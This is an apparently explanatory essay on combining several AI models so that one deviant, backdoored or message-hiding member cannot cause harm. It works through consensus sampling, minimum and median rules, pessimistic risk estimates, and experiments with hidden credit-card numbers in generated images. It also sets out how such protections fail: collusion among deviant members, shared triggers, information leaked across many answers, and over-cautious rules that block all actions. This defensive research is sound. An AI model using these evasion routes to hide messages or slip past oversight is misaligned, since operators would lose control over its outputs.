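If 9% of the tokens in a 500-token script are key, the script has 45 key tokens, and a deviant member with w = 0.01 has a 36% chance of writing at least one of them. Its chance of writing at least one token of any kind is much higher, at 99.3%. But the 36% figure holds only if the deviant member can't turn an ordinary token into a key one. In the experiment by Bigelow and colleagues, even an opening bracket could do this.

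On some tasks where nearly every token is key, accuracy falls faster than LeCun's formula predicts. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) gave models repetitive tasks with a single correct output and found that accuracy dropped sharply, typically at lengths between 10 and 300, which is far too short for the models to have run out of context. It attributes the drop to errors at different positions reinforcing one another. *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) proposes that small errors in a model's attention mechanism, which relates each token to earlier ones, build up until they cross a threshold. Its formula has two adjustable numbers and closely matched the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek R1 on many such tasks, with some exceptions.

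Errors might also make later errors more likely. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a rough formula in which the error rate grows by a constant factor at each step. If the rate started at 0.1% and grew by 1% per step, it would exceed 14% by step 500. Nobody has fitted the formula to data, so it is only an aid to intuition. But if honest members behaved this way, a few early deviant tokens could cause many later mistakes at steps where the deviant member was never drawn.

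### Results from imitation learning

A similar problem occurs in imitation learning, where a learner trains to predict an expert's action in each situation, for example by watching the expert drive. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that after training, the learner's own actions determine which situations it meets. After one mistake, it may face situations that the expert never got into, where its training is of little use. They proved a bound on the learner's cumulative loss that grows with the square of the length of the task.

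The square comes from assuming the worst after the first mistake. Suppose each of T steps has a probability e of a first mistake, and a mistake spoils that step and every later one. The expected number of spoiled steps is then at most

e × [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = eT(T + 1)/2.

With e = 0.0001 and T = 500, that is 12.5 steps. It would be 0.05 steps if a mistake spoiled only its own step, and about 0.5 steps with a recovery probability of c = 0.1.

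Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the square isn't always necessary. They study a learner trained with log loss, the loss that language models use, and compare its total reward with the expert's. If the rewards for a complete run always add up to between 0 and R, the learner's shortfall is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

8R × log(2N/δ) / n,

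where n is the number of demonstrations and N is the number of policies the learner can choose from. The length of the task doesn't appear. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, R is equal to the length, so the shortfall grows in proportion to the length instead of its square.

This result assumes that one of the N policies is exactly the expert's, that N does not grow quickly with the length of the task, and that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. The second assumption is reasonable if the learner uses the same network at every step, as language models do. If the expert acts partly at random, which is closer to how a language model samples its tokens, the guarantee is weaker, and the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the task's length.

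Foster and colleagues' proof counts a whole run as wrong if the learner departs from the expert anywhere in it, so it doesn't assume that the learner recovers from mistakes. A run can lose at most R, whatever happens after the departure. For the same reason, a deviant member can reduce the expected reward by at most wR in a sequence-level mixture. In a token-level mixture with w = 0.01, it can reduce the expected reward of a 500-token script by at most 0.993R.

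More training data wouldn't improve either limit. In the setting of Foster and colleagues, the shortfall shrinks with more data because the learner gets closer to the expert. But a mixture that gives a deviant member a fixed weight never becomes the average of the honest members, however well they are trained.

Training could still help the honest members recover. In online imitation learning, the learner acts, makes mistakes, and is told what the expert would have done in the situations that result. The benefit depends on the recoverability parameter, which is the most harm one wrong action can do if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. An operator could do something similar by letting the full mixture write scripts, deviant tokens included, and training the honest members on how a careful programmer would continue each one. This might raise c for the kinds of error that appear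 in training, but the failed experiment with artificial mistakes gives reason to doubt that the improvement would extend to other kinds. It wouldn't help once the server has deleted files, because even an expert who took over at the next token couldn't restore them.

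## Aggregation rules that limit the ratio instead of the difference

A mixture can turn a one-in-a-billion output into a one-in-a-hundred output, because averaging sets no limit on how many times larger a probability may become. Some other aggregation rules do set such a limit, but as a result they sometimes give no answer or discard good answers.

### The minimum of two models

An early rule of this kind came from work on copyright. Generative models sometimes reproduce items from their training data, and Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, looked for a way to make this provably rare. They split the training data in two and train one model on each half. If a copyrighted work appears in only one training example, one of the two models has never seen it and could reproduce it only by accident. The combined system gives each output y a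 probability proportional to the smaller of the two models' probabilities:

p(y) = min(q₁(y), q₂(y)) / Z.

Z is the sum of these minimums over all outputs. It measures how much the models overlap, and it equals 1 − TV(q₁, q₂). The minimum is never larger than either model's probability, so p(y) is at most q₁(y)/Z and at most q₂(y)/Z. Adding up the outputs in any event A gives

p(A) ≤ q(A) / (1 − TV(q₁, q₂)),

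where q can be either model. This is a ratio bound. If the two models are 0.5 apart, no event can be more than twice as probable as it is under the model that never saw the work.

In an example from the paper, each of two models outputs its own memorised text half the time, and otherwise the models agree completely. A plain average outputs one of the two texts half the time. The minimum rule never outputs either, because each text has probability zero under the other model.

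A sampler for this rule draws an output y from the first model and keeps it with probability q₂(y)/q₁(y), or always if that ratio is above 1. If it rejects the output, it draws again.

Vyas and colleagues call a system near access-free if no output is more than 2ᵏ times as probable as under a model trained without the copyrighted work, where k is an allowance in bits. In an image experiment, they added many copies of two photographs to a standard training set and set k to 500. The system rejected 3.5% of its images, and none of 2,000 samples reproduced either photograph. They estimate that a model without access would produce a given image exactly, pixel for pixel, with a probability of only about 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰, so an exact copy remains extremely unlikely even if it becomes 2⁵⁰⁰ times as probable. The guarantee is weaker for recognisable near-copies, the case that matters most, because a model without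 access is much more likely to produce one.

The minimum rule slightly improved predictions when applied token by token to two language models with 350 million parameters, and the average allowance was 0.228 bits per token. Over 500 tokens that adds up to 114 bits, a factor of about 2 × 10³⁴. A copied passage of 500 tokens would contain roughly 1,600 bits, so accidental copies of that length remain very improbable. But an allowance of 114 bits for a whole script does not by itself guarantee anything about a five-token command inside it.

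### Criticism of near access-freeness

Chen, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement*, found the definition hard to use. Checking it exactly for a whole sentence means comparing probabilities for every possible sentence, and the number of possible sentences grows exponentially with length, so they estimate it from samples. According to them, the allowances Vyas and colleagues reported are between 10 and 1,000 bits. A strict allowance may be impossible to meet if the two models disagree strongly on a prompt.

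Cohen (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, and proves that a near access-free system can still let users extract exact copies. The definition covers one prompt at a time, so a user can send a fixed series of prompts and recover k bits of the training data with each. A single prompt can also be enough, because for some training algorithms the minimum rule outputs an exact copy of a work when the prompt describes the work's ideas, which copyright doesn't protect. Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may be useful in practice, but proposes a different definition that covers everything a user does with the model.

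The minimum rule would fail completely if one of the models were hostile, which neither is in this setting. Suppose an honest model writes a harmful script one time in a million and a deviant model always writes it. The smaller of the two probabilities is one in a million for the harmful script and zero for everything else, so rescaling them to sum to one makes the harmful script certain. The ratio bound still holds, but its value, 1/(1 − TV), is now a million.

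### The median of several members

The rescaling causes this failure, and Kalai and colleagues avoid it by letting the system abstain (give no output). They start with a simpler rule, which gives each output a probability proportional to the median of the members' probabilities and works when most members are honest.

As long as the honest members are a majority, the median for any output lies between the lowest and the highest honest probability. It is therefore at most the sum of the honest probabilities. Before rescaling, the medians add up to at least Δ, the sum over all outputs of the smallest honest probability. The chance of a harmful output under the median rule is therefore at most

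(sum of the honest members' risks) / Δ,

where a member's risk is its own probability of producing something harmful. If two honest members each have a risk of one in a million and Δ is 0.5, the limit is four in a million, whatever the third member does.

Nobody knows an efficient way to sample from the median distribution when the outputs are long texts. The limit also depends on Δ, which an operator can't calculate without knowing which members are honest.

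### Consensus sampling step by step

Consensus sampling solves both problems. The operator chooses a number s, the number of members assumed to be safe, and a maximum number of rounds R. With n members in total, the procedure is:

1. Pick one of the n members at random and draw a complete output y from it.
2. Calculate the probability of y under every member.
3. Accept y with probability (mean of the s smallest probabilities) / (mean of all n probabilities).
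4. If step 3 rejects y, go back to step 1. After R rejections, abstain.

An output almost never passes step 3 if one member gives it a high probability and the others give it a very low one. With s = n, step 3 accepts every output, and the result is the plain mixture. With s = 1, the result is the minimum rule without the rescaling, and a single deviant member can make the system abstain every time.

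The proof of safety is short. Write f(y) for the mean of all n probabilities and g(y) for the mean of the s smallest. One round outputs y with probability

f(y) × g(y)/f(y) = g(y).

Now take any set of harmful outputs U, and consider the s members with the lowest risk of producing something in U. For each y, the s smallest probabilities have a mean no larger than the mean for these s members. Adding up over all y in U shows that one round produces a harmful output with a probability no larger than the mean risk of the s safest members. There are at most R rounds, so

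P(harmful output) ≤ R × (mean risk of the s safest members).

The proof holds for every U, so nobody has to define or recognise harm. This helps against the hidden messages and planted security flaws mentioned earlier, which inspection can miss.

### A worked example

Suppose three models write a script. The two honest models each write a harmful script with probability 10⁻⁶ and otherwise choose script A 60% of the time and script B 40%. The deviant model always writes the harmful script. The operator sets s = 2.

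| Output | Each honest member | Deviant member | Mixture | Mean of the two smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Script B | 0.4 | 0 | 0.267 | 0.2 |
| Harmful script | 0.000001 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.000001 |

The mixture produces a harmful script a third of the time. For consensus sampling, the last column gives the chance of each output in a single round. These chances sum to Z ≈ 0.5, so each round has about an even chance of ending with an accepted script. With at most R rounds, the system abstains with probability (1 − Z)ᴿ and outputs a harmful script with probability 10⁻⁶ × [1 − (1 − Z)ᴿ]/Z.

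| Rounds R | Abstains | Harmful scripts per million requests | Guaranteed maximum per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.0 | 1 |
| 2 | 25% | 1.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 6.25% | 1.9 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 2.0 | 10 |

With R = 4, the deviant member less than doubles the honest risk, whereas in the mixture it multiplies that risk by more than 300,000.

The system abstains less often when the ensemble is larger. Suppose 99 of the hospital's 100 models agree as these two do, the last always wipes the backups, and the operator sets s = 99 and R = 1. The system then wipes the backups once in a million requests and abstains on about 1% of requests, on which the mixture would have wiped the backups.

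### How often it abstains

Abstention depends on how much the honest members overlap. Kalai and colleagues prove a limit for the case where s is more than half of n. Let a = n − s be the number of members that may be deviant. Only a members are outside the set that gives y the s smallest probabilities, so any group of a + 1 members includes at least one member of that set. The largest of the s smallest probabilities is therefore at least as large as the lowest probability that anyone in the group gives y.

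Now choose the group of a + 1 honest members that overlap most, and write Δ for the sum of the smallest probability in that group over all outputs. Since g(y) is at least 1/s times the largest of the s smallest probabilities, Z is at least Δ/s, and

P(abstain) ≤ (1 − Δ/s)ᴿ.

In the worked example, the honest members are identical, so their overlap Δ is 1 and the limit on the probability of abstaining after R rounds is 0.5ᴿ. If Δ were only 0.2, the limit would be 0.9ᴿ. Guaranteeing at most 5% abstention would then take 29 rounds, and the guarantee on harm would be 29 times weaker than for a single round.

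Kalai and colleagues also prove that any other rule that abstains no more often than this one has a higher worst-case ratio of its risk to that of s members. A rule that never abstains can't guarantee a ratio below 1/Z.

Another of their proofs shows that consensus sampling gives the same distribution of outputs as some procedure in which the honest members write R drafts and the deviant members can only choose which one to release, or release nothing. With R = 4, the deviant members have five options, so they have at most log₂5 ≈ 2.3 bits of influence per answer. They can still steer towards a draft they like, as they could with repeated vetoes, but an honest member must have written it.

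### Two experiments

Kalai and colleagues first tested the method on strings of 64 random bits. One honest source gave each bit a 50% chance of being 1, and the other gave it a 52% chance. The deviant source fixed the bits in some secret positions to spell out a message of 1 to 16 bits. A string counted as harmful if it contained the message. They ran 20,000 trials per setting, so the 95% confidence intervals extend less than one percentage point on either side.

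Consensus sampling suppressed longer messages more strongly. It had little effect on a one-bit message, which an honest source produces by chance half the time. For a 16-bit message and five rounds, the formulas above give about three harmful strings in 100,000, if we ignore the second source's slight bias. The simulation's 20,000 trials would usually contain none, so they can't confirm a rate that low.

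The second experiment used Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that generates images as sequences of tokens. For each of 30 prompts, two sources were ordinary samples from the model, and the third hid an invented credit card number in the image. The numbers were invisible, but a decoder recovered them from all 150 altered images. The results follow, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Method | Abstained | Output contained a hidden number |
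|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 0% (0–12%) | 33% (17–53%) |
| Consensus sampling, R = 1 | 37% (20–56%) | 0% (0–12%) |
| Consensus sampling, R = 2 | 23% (10–42%) | 0% (0–12%) |
| Consensus sampling, R = 3 | 10% (2–27%) | 0% (0–12%) |
| Consensus sampling, R = 4 | 0% (0–12%) | 0% (0–12%) |

The mixture's 33% follows from its construction, since one source in three hides a number. The interval is what 10 images with a hidden number out of 30 would give.

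Kalai and colleagues call this a sanity check, which seems right. Both honest sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely. The theory predicts abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6.25%, and the measured rates are consistent with these. The deviant source was also easy to catch, because it gave its own image a probability of 1. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much separately trained models overlap, which is the hardest practical question.

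### Long texts and repeated requests

Even good models may overlap very little on long texts. Suppose two honest models choose between two equally good wordings at several independent places in a script. One chooses the first wording 60% of the time, and the other chooses it 40% of the time. A third, deviant model always writes something harmful, and the operator uses s = 2 and R = 4.

| Independent choices | Overlap of the honest models | Chance of abstaining |
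|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 13% |
| 20 | 37% | 44% |
| 100 | 4.4% | 92% |
| 500 | 0.0006% | over 99.99% |

More rounds don't solve this. With 500 choices and a one-in-a-million chance of harm from each honest model, getting abstention down to 5% would take about 720,000 rounds, and about 23% of requests would then get a harmful output. The honest models agree on an honest script so rarely that the tiny probability they both give the harmful one is no longer small by comparison.

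Real models are probably less extreme than this, because they tend to keep to the style the text has already used. But Kalai and colleagues point out that Vyas and colleagues found little overlap even between language models trained in the same way.

Overlap is easier to achieve when answers are short or tightly specified. For a yes-or-no question, two models overlap exactly as much as they agree. For longer outputs, Kalai and colleagues suggest steering all members towards one shared distribution, such as that of a small model that nobody suspects of hiding messages. The large models could give the small one hints or check its output. The hospital might do something similar by having the ensemble choose among 50 standard scripts and fill in a few values. Kalai and colleagues also cite CP-Fuse, a more practical model-combining method that came from the copyright work, as a sign that low overlap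 may not be a permanent obstacle.

The guarantee also applies to only one prompt at a time. Over 10,000 requests with R = 4, the chance of at least one harmful script in the worked example is about 1.9%, modestly above the 1% for an honest model alone. Hidden information accumulates faster, and at 2.3 bits per answer, the proof no longer rules out leaking a 67-bit card number after 29 answers.

The protection fails if more than n − s members are deviant. In the example, a second deviant model would raise the mean risk of the two safest members to about 50%. To defeat the protection with a hidden trigger, an attacker must therefore plant the same trigger in more than n − s members, which may be difficult. Jailbreaks, prompts that bypass a model's safety training, often work on many models at once, so consensus sampling helps less against them.

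The rule also discards any output that only one member would produce, even an excellent one. Kalai and colleagues accept this drawback because the member that produces it could be malicious.

### An attempt to remove abstention

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) criticises consensus sampling for abstaining too often and proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, which always gives an answer. The first R rounds are the same as in consensus sampling, except that the software keeps every rejected output and its acceptance probability. If all R rounds fail, it shortlists up to s outputs with the highest acceptance probabilities. For each shortlisted output, it adds up the n − s largest probabilities that members gave that output, and it releases the output with the largest sum.

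The paper's limit on risk is

R × (mean risk of the s safest members) + (1 − Z)ᴿ × ρ,

where ρ is the chance that the final selection releases something harmful. It calls the extra term negligible because Z is above zero. For a fixed Z, the term does shrink exponentially as R grows. But Z can be tiny, and the paper's guarantee also limits R to the number of members. With 100 members and 100 rounds, (1 − Z)ᴿ is below one in a million only if Z is at least 13%. With the 500 wording choices above, Z is about four in a million, so even after 100 rounds the term is over 99.9% of ρ.

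The term appears to be large. It equals the abstention rate of ordinary consensus sampling, which was between 72% and 83% in the paper's tests.

In the worked example with R = 4, all four rounds fail 6.25% of the time. The rejected outputs are then mostly copies of the harmful script, because the deviant member keeps proposing it. If fewer than two of the four are harmless, the shortlist of two includes the harmful script, which wins the last step because the deviant member gave it a probability of 1. This happens in about 59% of the cases where all four rounds fail, counting repeated outputs separately. The overall chance of harm is about 3.7%, compared with two in a million for ordinary consensus sampling. In this example, an operator who needed an answer every time would do much better to run the ordinary method until it accepts an output, which takes two rounds on average and keeps the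 risk at two in a million.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* reports much better results for its method, but those results depend on how it counts abstentions. Its main measure, the safe rate, is the share of requests for which a safe member wrote the final answer, so abstaining counts as a failure. The tests simulated members using probability distributions based on three Qwen models. The last two columns below are derived from the published rates.

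| Test | Safe rate, ordinary | Safe rate, reliable | Answers from unsafe members, ordinary | Answers from unsafe members, reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority of unsafe members | 20.4% | 82.9% | 7.8% | 17.1% |
| Half the members unsafe | 15.8% | 81.5% | 11.7% | 18.5% |
| Unsafe members collude | 1.5% | 67.9% | 15.6% | 32.1% |

On average, the new method released an unsafe member's answer for 23% of requests, against 12% for the original. If abstaining is safe, the new method is about twice as risky. If the hospital must have an answer, the new method looks better, because when the unsafe members colluded, safe members wrote 68% of the answers it gave and only about 9% of those the original gave. These percentages don't measure harm directly, because an unsafe member can write a harmless script.

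The paper also adds a feedback step. When someone later finds an answer unsafe, the software stops using the member that gave that answer the highest probability, at least for similar tasks. In simulations, about 90% of the members it identified were unsafe. But this step requires someone to recognise the harm, and consensus sampling was designed to avoid that requirement.

### Reported probabilities and the most pessimistic theory

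An administrator who reads an estimate of harm can't use consensus sampling directly, because it releases outputs instead of numbers. They can take the median of the models' estimates instead. If two honest models estimate the risk at one in a million and a deviant one estimates it at 100%, the average is 33% and the median is one in a million. As long as deviant members are a minority, the median stays within the range of the honest estimates.

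This also means that the median ignores a lone correct member. In the earlier case of one correct model at 90% and 99 others at 2%, the median is 2%. In their 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues instead use the highest estimate among the theories that are still plausible.

They give two versions. The first multiplies each theory's posterior probability by its estimate of harm, picks the theory with the largest product, and reports that theory's estimate. It relies on the earlier result that, with enough independent data, the true theory's posterior approaches 1 and so becomes the highest of all. Call that posterior P* and the true theory's harm estimate h*, and write P′ and h′ for the theory that the rule picks. Then

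P* × h′ ≥ P′ × h′ ≥ P* × h*.

The first step holds because P* is the highest posterior, and the second because the rule picks the largest product. Dividing by P* gives h′ ≥ h*, so the reported risk is at least the true risk. The theorem doesn't establish how much data is enough.

The second version drops the assumption of independent data. It ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The reported risk is the highest estimate among those it keeps. For example, with α = 0.05:

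| Theory's posterior | Its estimate of harm | Combined posterior so far | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1% | 0.60 | yes |
| 0.30 | 2% | 0.90 | yes |
| 0.09 | 30% | 0.99 | yes |
| 0.01 | 100% | 1.00 | no |

The rule reports 30%, while the posterior average is 4.9%.

If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the reported risk is never below the true risk for any action. When the true theory generates the data, the reciprocal of its posterior doesn't rise on average, so by a standard inequality, the chance that the posterior ever falls below δ times the prior is at most δ. As long as the posterior stays above that level, the rule keeps the true theory, so the highest estimate can't be lower than the true one.

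Under this rule, a deviant theory's low estimate can't hide a danger, since another theory's higher estimate still counts. But a deviant theory can cause any number of false alarms if its posterior is large enough for the rule to keep it. Every model in the hospital's ensemble has a weight of 0.01, so at any α below 0.01 a single model can block every script.

### Would it block everything?

Bengio and colleagues tested both versions on their simulated agent, which picks among ten options for up to 25 steps and dies if a reward exceeds a threshold. The agent starts with 1,024 equally likely theories about how each option's features affect its reward.

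With α close to 1, the second version used very few theories, rarely blocked anything, and often let the agent die. With α close to 0, it rejected almost every action, even with a lenient threshold for blocking, so the agent seldom died but earned little reward. At values in between, it performed about as well as the posterior average, sometimes with less reward and more deaths. The first version was about as cautious as the second with a low α.

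The theorem gives a meaningful guarantee only at cautious settings of α. Each theory has a prior of 1/1,024, so 95% confidence requires α below about 0.00005. The settings that let the agent do something useful are well above that.

A real system would have far more theories, and some of them would predict harm almost everywhere. One might be "an action is harmful whenever people don't understand what it does". It is simple, so it has a reasonable prior, and it fits ordinary records well, since people understand most of the actions in them. If the rule keeps this theory, the hospital can never run a script that its staff don't fully understand. Raising α until the theory drops out might also exclude a theory of similar weight that correctly predicts harm.

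The rule can prevent people from collecting the data that would normally settle the matter. If a pessimistic theory leads the rule to block an action, nobody finds out whether the action was harmless, so the theory keeps its weight. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution first among their open problems, and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe behaviour. That would supply some of the missing evidence, but only about actions the mentor is willing to try. They also note that finding all the plausible theories is much harder than estimating the posterior average. For instance, ten theories sampled at random from the posterior would miss a correct theory with a weight of 0.01 about 90% of the time.

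An operator could soften the rule by using the second-highest estimate, so that one deviant member can't block a script alone. With 99 models at 2% and one at 90%, that rule gives 2%, which is right if the lone model is deviant and wrong if it is the only correct one. No rule based only on the estimates can handle both cases correctly, because the estimates are the same in each. The operator needs other evidence about the lone model, such as its past accuracy or its reasons for predicting harm.
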